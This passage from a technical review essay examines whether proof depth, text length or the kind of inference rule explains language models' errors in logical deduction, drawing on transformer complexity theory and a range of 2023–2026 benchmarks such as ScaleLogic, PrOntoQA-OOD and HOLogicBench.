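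Other factors had larger effects than length. Translating into HOL Light instead of Lean multiplied the odds of success by about ten. Wu, George and Anandkumar report median lengths of 3,992 characters for failures and 1,978 for successes. They call these source lengths in one place but appear to treat them as output lengths in another. Most of the source files are longer than that, so these are probably output lengths.

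### Studies that measure structure

In *X-RAY*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied formal structure instead. They had a language model translate school problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry into code that a solver can run. They then changed the code in controlled ways, checked that each new problem had exactly one answer, and gave the new problems to eight models. On GSM8K, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 80% on the altered ones. On MATH, a harder set, it fell from almost 100% to 73%.

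Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to a problem. Refinement adds a condition that narrows the existing solutions. In one problem, the task is to count the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7, and a refined version also requires the sum of the digits to be prime. Restructuring changes the form of the problem. In one example, the task is to find which stamps can make up every amount from 1 to 100 cents, and the restructured version adds a third denomination. Gao and colleagues conclude that models handle refinement fairly well and restructuring much worse. But their two detailed examples use different problems, so the stamp problem may simply be harder.

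Gao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against pairs of structural measures. For all eight models, the hardest combination was deep reasoning with complex expressions, and accuracy dropped much more when both rose than when only one did. This is good evidence that a single number for depth is too crude, although the plots have few or no problems where both are highest. Structure didn't explain every error, since 34 of the 100 wrong answers by o4-mini that they read had the right logic but wrong arithmetic. They didn't compare any of their measures with the length of the text, which usually grows with the number of conditions or denominations.

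*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) directly compares structure with stated difficulty in a different kind of reasoning. It tests models on arguments whose conclusions can be overturned by new information. Its problem generator has 15 difficulty levels, with longer derivations and more interacting arguments at later levels. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 57.5% of the problems in the first five levels and 35.0% in the last five. Once the analysis accounted for each problem's structural features, the level had no detectable association with success in 11 of the 12 tasks. This favours structure over level as a predictor, but the level determines those features, so it could add little information beyond them.

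### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison between structure and length should meet five conditions.

**The text should match.** Shallow and deep problems need the same amount of text, and preferably the very same text.

The problems being compared should use matching wording, because wording can affect a model's answers, as the results on universal facts and Mystery Blocksworld show. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) also found that rewriting a logical formula without changing its logic could sharply alter one model's answers.

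The mix of correct answers, and any clues to them, should be the same at every depth. In ProofWriter, answering "refuted" whenever the conclusion contains a negation, and "proved" otherwise, scores 94.5%. Juran and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained small models on deep proofs, because the conclusions that deep proofs refuted were especially likely to be negated. An apparent benefit of depth disappeared when they balanced the negations.

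This question should be tested on several models. Testing only DeepSeek on the constructed problems would have suggested that the number of steps doesn't matter, while testing only gpt-oss would have suggested that it matters enormously.

**Length and structure should be compared by how well they predict errors on unseen problems.** A coefficient describes the problems used to estimate it. A better test fits one model of the errors with length and another with structure, then compares their predictions for problems that neither model was fitted to. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy this condition is to miss. It combines logical operators and reasoning steps into a single complexity score whose scale was chosen partly to fit the observed results better, so a close match with those results is to be expected.

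| Experiment | Text | Wording | Labels | Models | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juran and colleagues, FLD×2 | No | Tested separately | Partly | 2 | No |
| Juran and colleagues, constructed problems | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3 | No |
| Al-Negheimish and colleagues, shared text | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | No |
| Qin and colleagues | By regression | No | Does not apply | 4 | Partly |
| *ITPEVAL* | By regression | No | Does not apply | 5 | No |
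| Gao and colleagues | No | Partly | Does not apply | 8 | No |

"Does not apply" means the model has to write an answer rather than choose from a few labels. Qin and colleagues come closest to meeting the last condition. They predicted scores for questions left out of the fit, then sorted those questions into nine groups by the amount and scatter of the evidence. In eight of the groups, the average score was within one point of the prediction. But they don't report how much worse the predictions would be without depth.

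The shared-text experiment meets the most conditions, but it compares depth with text length, and all the steps in its proofs are necessary. Testing whether avoidable steps matter requires problems with the same stated length but different numbers of mandatory steps. Juran and colleagues built two such sets of training problems, both with planted proofs that average 5.8 steps. An average of only 2.5 steps are mandatory in one set, compared with 5.8 in the other. The labels match, and the texts average 472 and 490 characters. They used these sets only to train a small model, and after they balanced the negations, the choice of training set made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy on any of eight tests. Giving both sets to language models as test questions would test much more directly whether avoidable steps cause errors.

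## Why is depth hard for a transformer, and does writing out the steps help?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The first layer updates an internal representation of every token at once, using information from the other tokens. Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it. Researchers call one run through all the layers a forward pass. A transformer with 48 layers updates the representations 48 times in a forward pass, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

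A longer text gives each layer more work but doesn't add layers. Suppose each layer could apply every rule whose conditions are already met. In the running example, the first layer would derive q and r, the second q∧r, and the third s. Three layers would still be enough for a hundred independent copies of the argument, because each layer could work on all the copies at once. But a chain of 100 implications would need 100 layers, so a 48-layer model couldn't finish it this way. So if a model answers straight away, proof depth should matter more than proof size.

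Writing out the steps changes this, because a language model produces one token per forward pass and the next pass takes that token as part of its input. Once the model has written "the guard woke", later passes can use that statement as if it were a premise. A hundred written tokens allow up to a hundred times as many rounds in sequence. But the model benefits only if it writes the steps down, and on ProLoNg's deepest problems several models wrote fewer than four tokens per required statement.

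### Circuits and their depth

Complexity theorists make this argument precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates. Each gate takes some bits and outputs one bit, which later gates can use as input. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Proof size and proof depth are defined the same way, with rule applications in place of gates. If all gates at the same level work simultaneously, depth measures how long the circuit takes to run, and size measures how much hardware it needs.

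A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that TC⁰ contains every problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass, provided its number of layers is fixed and its numerical precision grows only like log n.

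Several larger classes help to locate the problems outside its reach:

- NC¹: circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows like log n.
- L: programs whose working memory grows like log n.
- NL: the same, except that the program may guess which step to take, and all its guesses are lucky.
- P: programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n (polynomial time).
- NP: problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

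Each class contains the ones before it, and TC⁰ lies inside NC¹. A second paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes out.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L |
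| About n | At least every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the order of five cards through n swaps |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume a slightly generalized version of the standard architecture.

Many of the tests in earlier sections use only facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", which logicians call Horn clauses. Deciding what follows from Horn clauses is P-complete, meaning that one can translate every problem in P into one of this kind. An ordinary program can decide what follows in time proportional to the length of the text, so a transformer that writes polynomially many steps can in principle solve all such problems, however deep. A transformer that answers immediately could solve them all only if TC⁰ and P were the same class.

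### Which limits depend on unproved assumptions?

Everything in the table above is a theorem, but the claims that transformers *cannot* do certain kinds of deduction also assume that two of the classes differ.

| Claim about inputs of unlimited length | Assumption |
|---|---|
| With no written steps, a transformer cannot track the order of five cards | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| With no written steps, it cannot always tell whether a chain of single-premise rules leads from a to f | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
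| With no written steps, it cannot solve all Horn-clause problems | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| With about log n written steps, it still cannot solve them all | L ≠ P |
| With polynomially many written steps, it can solve them all | None |
| With polynomially many written steps, it cannot decide every deduction problem in propositional logic | P ≠ NP |

The last row concerns problems with unrestricted use of "or" and "not", for which nobody knows a method that stays fast.

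Complexity theorists widely believe all five assumptions, but their status is worth checking after a burst of AI-generated proofs in autumn 2026. In October, OpenAI released a proof that random choices add no power to programs with logarithmic memory. This result is about L, but it doesn't separate L from P. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of the results OpenAI released that day brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

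In November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why the result doesn't carry over to P versus NP. Algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so a limit on algebraic circuits need not apply to ordinary circuits, and the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The other four assumptions also appear to remain unproved.

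### What a transformer can compute and what it learns

A proof that transformers can't solve a problem covers every possible setting of their weights, so it applies to any trained model. A proof that they can solve it only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. For example, Zhang and colleagues could set BERT's weights by hand to solve problems that BERT didn't learn to solve reliably.

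The negative results also give little information about any particular depth. They show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail on some inputs if inputs can grow without limit, but the failures might begin at depth 10 or depth 10,000.

A transformer doesn't necessarily need a separate layer for each level of a proof. The small networks that Saparov and colleagues studied could merge single-premise rules, doubling the length of the path they covered with each layer. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve such problems if their number of layers grows like log n. Ten doublings cover a chain of about a thousand links.

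Merging rules is much harder when they have several premises. If C and D together imply E, and C and D each follow from two other statements, the merged rule for E has four premises. Merging ten levels of such rules can produce one with 1,024 premises. The shape of a proof could therefore affect how many layers a model needs, even when the proof's depth stays the same.

### Do more layers replace written steps?

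Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested this in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* by training small transformers with 8 to 128 layers. They used Horn-clause problems from the two generators by Zhang and colleagues. The training problems came from Rule-Priority and had up to 30 letters and a depth of up to 6. The test problems came from both generators and a variant of Label-Priority, and had up to 60 letters and a depth of up to 12.

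Each network learned to answer the same problems in two ways, by stating immediately whether the conclusion was provable and by writing out the derivation before answering. Vompa and Tammet masked the two outputs from each other, so the direct answer couldn't draw on the written steps.

They also made it harder to guess the answer from superficial cues. For each training problem, they built a nearly identical one with the opposite answer, for example by removing a rule that the proof needed and adding a useless one. Adding these problems reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

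The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Label-Priority problems with up to 30 letters. For an unprovable conclusion, "depth" means the number of rounds of applying the rules before nothing new follows.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written out, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written out, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
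| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

With 48 or more layers, direct answers came within one percentage point of written-out ones at every depth seen in training. Forty-eight is far more than the theory requires, since a network that applied one level of rules per layer would need only about six. Vompa and Tammet can't fully explain the excess.

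On deeper problems, 128 layers reduced the gap from about 24 points to 5. Vompa and Tammet conclude that written steps remain necessary for proofs deeper than those in training. "Helpful" would fit their numbers better than "necessary", because the largest network still got 93.2% of these problems right without written steps. On Rule-Priority problems of depth 7 to 12 with up to 60 letters, it did better without them (88.9% against 81.0%). One possible reason is that these larger problems need longer derivations than any it was trained to write. Small differences on deeper problems may also be due to chance, since the 8-layer network's score fell from 62.7% to 58.3% when averaged over three training runs.

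Adding layers worked much better than widening them. A network with 8 wide layers and roughly as many parameters as the 128-layer one answered 90.6% of the shallower problems directly, but only 63.0% of the deeper ones. This fits the idea that direct answers involve too few sequential steps of computation.

Extra layers helped only if the network had also trained on written derivations. Without that training, a 16-layer network got 53.9% of the shallower problems right and a 32-layer network got 61.6%. With it, they got 96.6% and 99.6% (see the table). Both networks had enough layers, but training on answers alone didn't teach them to use those layers.

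The number of premises per rule also affected accuracy, as expected if merging takes extra computation. On Rule-Priority problems of depth 6, a 4-layer network scored 92% when every rule had one premise and 60% when every rule had three. An 8-layer network scored 95% and 81%. Vompa and Tammet also checked which answer an 8-layer network favoured at each layer. With single-premise rules, it usually settled on the right answer within about log₂(depth) layers, as doubling would allow. With three premises, it needed about as many layers as the proof had levels. But some of the single-premise answers probably came from shortcuts, because a 2-layer network scored 85% on those problems at depth 6, where even perfect doubling takes three rounds.

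The networks were tiny, and their input marked each token as a fact, a premise or a conclusion, so they didn't have to parse sentences. For comparison, Vompa and Tammet gave problems of up to depth 6 to openly available language models with about 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on Label-Priority problems fell to chance, about 50%, at depth 2. When Qwen 3 wrote out its steps, it stayed above 90% on both generators. Models of this size have dozens of layers, so a shortage of layers can't explain failures at depth 2. Their training evidently hadn't taught them to do this kind of deduction in a single pass.

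### A study in which reasoning prompts hurt

*When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), a two-page student abstract for the AAAI conference, reports the opposite pattern. It concludes that prompts allowing intermediate steps help a little at shallow depths and often hurt at greater ones, compared with prompts that ask only for the answer. The study tested five models on ProofWriter and on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships.

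On CLUTRR, GPT-5 gained 10 points from the reasoning prompt at depth 2, and the gain disappeared on deeper puzzles. Its ProofWriter results were more dramatic:

| ProofWriter depth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 60% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, reasoning prompt | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each dataset contributed only 100 questions across five depths, or about 20 per depth, so a gain of 10 percentage points amounts to two questions. Every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 10%, so each one may be based on as few as ten questions.

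The zeros are a more serious problem. DeepSeek-32B and GLM-4.5-Air scored 0% on ProofWriter at all four of these depths with both kinds of prompt, although random guessing among two or three labels would be right at least a third of the time. Weak reasoning can't produce that result. It looks more like the scoring failed to extract the models' answers, or the replies were cut off before the answer. Either fault would affect long written reasoning most. The paper doesn't give the prompts or the output length limits, so readers can't check for these faults.

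The direct prompt isn't a clean comparison either, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and may have worked through the steps before answering, even when the prompt asked only for a label. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) found that leading models from 2025 scored close to the maximum on ProofWriter's depth-5 problems when they wrote out their reasoning. Ikramullah and colleagues' results are therefore not good evidence that written steps become harmful as proofs get deeper.

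### Handing the proof to a solver

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke mainly asked whether a language model should do the deduction at all. In the alternative they tested, the model only translates the problem into formal logic. It turns each premise, such as "If the alarm rang, then the guard woke", and the question into formulas. A program then converts the formulas into the input format of a solver such as Prolog or Z3, which works out the answer.

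The solver takes over choosing rules, searching and tracking what has been derived, which are the parts of the task that need many operations in sequence. The model still has to translate every premise, and a single mistranslation can break the proof.

To keep the comparison simple, Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem. If the model's formulas were malformed, the system picked an answer at random. On three standard tests, including ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems with up to five steps, the solver improved the strongest models' results by less than one percentage point, and sometimes not at all.

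They then used the method behind ProverQA to generate longer problems, with up to 17 steps. Their "depth" counts inference steps, so it is closer to proof size. At 14 to 17 steps, models that wrote out their own reasoning retained 62.2% of their accuracy, while models with a solver retained 76.7%. The models with a solver also handled distractors better.

The loss that remained with the solver must come almost entirely from errors in translation, because the rules in these problems are simple enough for a solver to apply reliably at any of these lengths. Longer proofs need more premises, which give more chances for a mistranslation. If the longest problems had 15 more premises than the short ones, a mistranslation rate of just under 2% per premise would be enough to lower retention to 76.7%. That part of the decline would then come from the amount of text to translate, not from depth.

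The other 14.5 points may not all come from the deduction itself, because the two routes don't make the same reading errors. A model that reasons in English can tolerate an inconsistent name or a missing bracket that would make a solver fail.

Wang and colleagues' filtering may also have narrowed the gap. They discarded any problem on which a language model's answer, based on the English text, differed from the solver's. This removed bad translations, but it also removed problems that were too hard for the language model, which are probably most common among problems with the longest proofs.

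## Does it matter which rules a proof uses?

A language model that writes out its steps can safely reuse the result of modus ponens as a premise, because anything modus ponens derives from true statements is also true. This isn't safe in a subproof, which starts from an assumption that may be false. After a model writes "Suppose the alarm rang. Then the guard woke," both claims are part of its input, and it must stop relying on them once it discharges the assumption. Two proofs of the same depth can therefore require different amounts of work to track which statements are still usable.

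### Three rules in three lines each

| Rule | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The alarm rang. | If the alarm rang, the guard woke. | So the guard woke. |
| Proof by cases | Suppose the thief used the door. Then the alarm rang. | Suppose the thief used the window. Then the alarm rang. | The thief used one or the other, so the alarm rang. |
| Proof by contradiction | Suppose the alarm rang. | Then the guard woke, but the guard slept all night. | So the alarm did not ring. |

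(The proof by cases also relies on premises that the door and the window both have alarms, and the proof by contradiction on the premise that the alarm would wake the guard.)

A solver can use modus ponens without a plan by applying it wherever possible until it derives the goal, which is roughly how ProofWriter's step-by-step version worked. Subproofs require more planning because each starts from an assumption that may not be among the premises, so the solver has to come up with it. In a proof by cases, the solver must also finish every branch without using one branch's assumption in another. But proofs can be hard to find even without subproofs, as they notoriously are in Hilbert-style systems, which use axioms and little more than modus ponens.

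### Rules that models had to see first

PrOntoQA-OOD, the 2023 successor to PrOntoQA, adds five rules to modus ponens: the introduction and elimination rules for "and", the introduction rule for "or", proof by cases and proof by contradiction. "OOD" means "out of demonstration", because the test proofs can differ from the worked examples in the prompt. In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, Saparov, Pang and colleagues gave the problems to four now-obsolete models (GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5) and used a program to check every proof the models wrote.

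When the prompt contained eight examples of the rule being tested, most of the models could use most of the rules. When the examples instead showed the other five rules, the models could still use both rules for "and" as well as ∨-introduction, and to some extent modus ponens. But they didn't produce proofs by cases or by contradiction without an example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 still solved contradiction problems with modus tollens, which derives "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B" without a subproof.

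A typical failure on proof by cases began with the premise that Max is a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus. GPT-3.5's next sentence was "Max is a tumpus." It treated one of three possibilities as a fact, so everything it derived from that claim was unsupported.

The generator also controls depth and width, where width is the number of premises a step combines. With examples of depth 2, accuracy fell as the test proofs grew to depth 5. It mostly fell even when the examples were as deep as the test proofs, so the models struggled largely with depth itself rather than the jump from shallow examples. On wider steps, several models could take apart a long "and" statement, but only GPT-3.5 could build one. Models combined rules better than Saparov and colleagues expected. In most tests, the models did about as well on mixed proofs when each example showed a single rule as when the examples were mixed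 too.

These results don't show which rule is hardest at a given depth. The single-rule problems for cases and contradiction all have a stated depth of 1, because the researchers considered nested versions too complex even for people. That label also hides some work. A contradiction problem might state that everything that is a wumpus or a tumpus is a lempus, and that Alex is not a lempus. The task is to prove that Alex is neither a wumpus nor a tumpus:

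1. Suppose Alex is a wumpus, and infer that Alex is a wumpus or a tumpus.
2. Infer that Alex is a lempus.
3. This contradicts a premise, so Alex is not a wumpus.
4. Repeat all three steps for "tumpus", then join the two results with "and".

Counted the same way as the proofs about the thief, this proof has size 7 and depth 4, while the modus ponens problems in the same comparison have size 2 and depth 2. Proof size can't explain why examples of a rule helped so much, but because the proofs differ in size, the accuracies can't be read as a ranking of the rules.

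### ScaleLogic and the cost of depth

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much training a model needs to reason at a given depth, and whether that amount depends on the logic. Their generator, ScaleLogic, has five levels, each adding one kind of statement to those in the level before.

Each problem lists some facts and rules and offers four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The generator builds a proof for each conclusion, working backwards from it, and then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one premise in each. This makes it hard to pick the right answer from its appearance. Property names are random five-letter strings.

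Depth, written D, is the number of rules on the longest branch from a given fact to the conclusion. A rule with two conditions counts as one step, so the running example about the thief would have depth 2 here instead of 3.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, and training strengthened the attempts that ended in the right answer. For each maximum depth D they trained a separate copy on problems of depth 1 to D, and counted the training steps T until it got 90% of new problems right. In every logic the results closely fit a power law:

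T = a × D^γ

The constant a scales the cost, and γ sets how fast the cost grows with depth D. Doubling the depth multiplies the cost by (2D)^γ / D^γ = 2^γ.

| Logic | Example of the new kind of statement | γ | Cost of doubling depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | If Alice is a cat, Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adds "and" | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
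| Adds "not" | If Alice is a mammal, Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adds "or" | If Alice is a pet, Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Adds "all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The differences between logics grow with depth. Going from depth 4 to depth 16 multiplies the training needed by about 4 in the simplest logic and 37 in the richest. One copy of the model learned "if–then" problems up to depth 96 in 80 training steps, while another needed 98 steps to learn the richest logic up to depth 8.

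The levels with "or" seem to include proof by cases, although Wang and colleagues write that their proofs contain no hypothetical derivations, such as proofs by contradiction. If Alice is a cat or a dog, the generator may add the rules that cats are mammals and that dogs are mammals, and the solver must conclude that Alice is a mammal. In natural deduction, that takes a subproof for each animal. Proof by contradiction is absent, which may be why adding "not" raised γ by only 0.10.

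The exact exponents should be treated with some caution, because each comes from a handful of depths and the ranges differ between logics. Refitting the curves on depths 6 to 14 only lowered the exponent for the logic with "and" from 1.67 to 1.47. The exponent γ also depends on how the model is trained, as well as on the logic. With "and", γ was 1.33 when the problems gradually became deeper and 2.36 when the model was trained only on the deepest ones, which is higher than the 2.11 for "or" in the table. The order of the five logics is more reliable, because it was the same on the larger Qwen3-8B (from 0.99 to 2.53) and, for the three logics tested, on a model from the Ministral family.

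Each training step also takes more computation when the texts and answers are longer. When training is measured in arithmetic operations instead of steps, the exponents range from 1.44 to 3.12, so doubling the depth requires between 2.7 and 8.7 times as many operations.

### Could longer texts or extra words explain it?

Longer prompts are unlikely to explain why the models struggled with richer rules, even though those rules take more words to state. The model needed 12 steps to learn "if–then" problems up to depth 16, which averaged 725 tokens, but 98 steps to learn problems in the richest logic up to depth 8, which averaged 744.

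The fitted curves support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues fitted training cost against prompt length L, as T ∝ L^β, and β rose from 1.33 to 3.27. Combining the two fits gives L ∝ D^(γ/β), and γ/β lies between 0.79 and 0.84 in all five logics, so the text grows with depth at nearly the same rate in each. This also makes proof size an unlikely explanation, because the text has to state every rule that a proof uses, and in the richest logic a rule can apply to at most two people.

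Counting a two-condition rule as one step doesn't explain the differences either. If every step counted as two, T would be a × (2D)^γ, which changes the constant but not γ.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers added words from the richer logics to problems in the simplest one. A rule might read, "For any X, if X is abcde and True, then X is bcdef or False." The additions don't change the rule's meaning, so the proof stays the same. The exponent changed only slightly, from 1.06 to 0.98 over the depths compared. Up to depth 24, the original problems took 20 steps to learn and the reworded ones 25, while problems with a real "and" took 95. Having to establish two conditions slowed learning much more than reading the word "and" did.

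They also added "or" before "not" to check whether the order mattered. Adding "or" directly to "and" raised the exponent from 1.47 to 1.95, whereas adding "not" raised it only to 1.60.

### Learning cost is not an error rate

The exponent γ measures how hard it was to train a model to 90% accuracy. A large γ doesn't mean that the trained model makes more mistakes, because every copy on these curves had reached that accuracy, whichever logic it had learned.

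The paper contains less evidence about errors at test time, but that evidence supports the same conclusion. Before any training, Qwen3-4B scored 34% on the richest logic up to depth 8, where guessing would score 25%. For the "if–then" logic, Wang and colleagues left out maximum depths below 16 because the model was already close to their cut-off of 85%. With the same weights, the model could therefore follow simple rules to much greater depths than rich ones.

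They also tested six much larger models on the richest logic, with 30 problems at each depth. GPT-4o was close to guessing by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. Reasoning models stayed accurate at greater depths, but all of them declined markedly beyond depth 12. At depth 28, a trained copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B got 40% right, and only Qwen3.5-397B matched it among the six. Specialized training can evidently make up for a large difference in size, although even the trained copies approached guessing at about three times the depth they had trained on. The larger models weren't tested on the simpler logics, so we can't tell how much of their error is due to depth and how much to the rules.

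### What carries over to other tasks

Training on the richest logic also improved accuracy on other tasks. Qwen3-4B initially averaged 49.4% across eight benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics and science questions. The copy trained on the richest logic up to depth 14 averaged 60.1%, a gain of 10.66 points, while the best "if–then" copy averaged 52.0%. The richest-logic copy had also trained for longer, 414 steps in all, but it was already ahead when every copy had trained for about 100 steps (a gain of 6.3 points against 2.3). On multiple-choice ZebraLogic puzzles, training on the richest logic up to depth 8 raised accuracy from 64.7% to 75.1%.

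These gains depended on how the model learned. A copy trained on written-out correct proofs got 97.3% of new ScaleLogic problems right, compared with 90.3% after reinforcement learning, but its average on the eight benchmarks fell sharply to 24.1%. Rewarding the model only for using the right answer format gave no gain.

Some of the benefit may have little to do with logic. During reinforcement learning on the richest logic, answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, so the model may partly have learned to work for longer before reaching a conclusion, which would help on most mathematics problems. The comparison at 100 steps doesn't settle this, because answers tended to grow more in the richer logics.

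### Reasoning about the rules themselves

ScaleLogic's richest level still applies fixed rules to individuals. Higher-order logic can also express statements about the rules themselves, for example that an emergency order overrides a municipal regulation. For *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 1,379 problems of this kind from legal rules and a university's reimbursement policy, and checked the answers with the proof assistant Isabelle.

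They sort the problems by what a solver has to do with a policy. These categories are kinds of task, not rules of inference in Gentzen's sense, and one problem can belong to several. The table gives averages, which for accuracy are taken over 16 model configurations.

| What the problem involves | Accuracy | Depth | Steps | Length of case (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a condition across policies (quantification) | 81.3% | 6.3 | 12.8 | 76 |
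| One policy overriding another (relation) | 79.4% | 6.3 | 12.0 | 88 |
| Modifying a policy (transformation) | 69.3% | 6.7 | 19.2 | 172 |
| Combining policies (composition) | 44.5% | 6.7 | 40.0 | 382 |
| Choosing the applicable policy (selection) | 43.5% | 6.9 | 40.9 | 382 |

The depths are nearly equal, so depth can't account for a gap of almost 38 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that composition and selection are harder because they involve many interacting rules and conditions. But those problems also take about three times as many steps as quantification problems and have case descriptions five times as long. Accuracy correlates with step count and description length at least as well as it does with the kind of task.

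The subject matter differs too. All 300 law problems are labeled quantification and no finance problem is, while composition and selection occur only in finance. The published averages imply that overall accuracy on finance was about 46%. Many finance problems combine two to five expense claims or categories of staff, which gives a model several chances to make an error. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the logical operation from the effects of the domain or the amount of work.

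Letting models reason for longer helped most on composition problems. In three pairs of configurations, "thinking" raised accuracy on these problems by 3, 11 and 16 points, but lowered it on quantification problems by 1 to 7 points. This fits the idea that composition problems need more steps.

### When deeper problems were easier

Accuracy generally fell with depth in HOLogicBench, but it rose with depth on the quantification problems. When Wu and colleagues split these law problems by correct outcome, they found that accuracy fell with depth if nobody was liable and rose for all other outcomes. They conclude that the effect of depth depends on the structure of the rules and on whether a decisive rule is available.

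That explanation is plausible, since a deeper legal case may contain an article that overrides everything else and settles the matter. But it mostly describes the pattern and has not been tested as a cause, and the paper's appendix states that the curves show only associations. The split is by verdict, not by whether a case contains a decisive rule, and nobody added or removed such a rule to see whether accuracy changed.

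The way depth is measured also makes the results harder to interpret. Depth is the length of the longest chain in the formalized explanations, which may be longer than the shortest sufficient proof. For outcomes other than "no liability", it also counts one more definition, which produces the legal result, so the mix of verdicts can change with depth just because of how the researchers count. If some verdicts are easier for models than others, that alone could change the shape of the combined curve, although it wouldn't explain the rise among the other outcomes.

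### Is the rule the cause?

A rule could look hard because its problems use awkward sentences. This is a serious worry for proof by contradiction. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) describes examples in which the first premise has the form "Everything that is a tumpus or a rompus is a lempus" and the conclusion joins two negated sentences. A modus ponens problem can use a sentence as simple as "All cats are carnivores". Wording alone can lower accuracy sharply, as Juran and colleagues noted of Mystery Blocksworld.

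However, wording doesn't explain ScaleLogic's results, because the idle words there had so little effect. The word "not" also doesn't seem to be a general obstacle. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests conclusions that allow exceptions. It found that neither negation nor longer arguments systematically hurt the performance of models that scored above 90%, though a few of them had trouble with particular patterns.

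Rarity in the training data is harder to rule out. PrOntoQA-OOD found that models could use both kinds of subproof after seeing eight examples but not before, so they had the capacity to use these rules but did not do so by default. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) reports a related effect for proofs about categories in medicine, biology and food. Stating the inference rules in the prompt improved Qwen3-32B's scores two- to threefold but did little for o4-mini, which suggests that o4-mini already knew the rules. Some of Qwen's gain came from formatting its answers correctly, so familiarity with the logic explains only part of the improvement.

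Nobody has counted how often each rule occurs in the models' training data, but *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted patterns in the reasoning that models write. It found 2,514 places where a model worked through alternatives by assuming one at a time, and 161 where it assumed something to refute it. Current reasoning models evidently consider cases without prompting, which the models of 2023 did not. Proof by contradiction is about sixteen times rarer, but perhaps only because few problems need it.

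Rarity alone is a poor explanation for the ScaleLogic exponents. If the model only needed time to learn an unfamiliar rule and could then use it at any depth, the rule would add about the same number of training steps to every point on the curve. A fixed addition matters most where T is small, so it would flatten the curve and lower γ. The richer logics have higher exponents, so the extra training they need must grow with depth. Having to establish several conditions at each step, or to keep several possibilities open, would have that effect.

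I would therefore treat the kind of rule as a real cause of how much training a model needs to handle deeper proofs. The evidence that it causes errors at test time is much weaker, particularly for subproofs. PrOntoQA-OOD tested models that are now obsolete, ScaleLogic leaves out proof by contradiction, and HOLogicBench doesn't separate the effect of the kind of task from the effect of problem size.

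The running example is a cleaner test, because its conditional proof, proof by cases and proof by contradiction all have the same size and depth. A generator could lengthen the argument from p to s by the same amount in each version, so that the versions differ only in the closing rule and one premise. The fork in the example would also block the detour that GPT-3.5 took, because modus tollens alone can't get from ¬s back to ¬p. Applied to ¬s and (q∧r)→s, it gives ¬(q∧r), from which neither ¬q nor ¬r follows.

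## Are problems that are hard for solvers also hard for language models?

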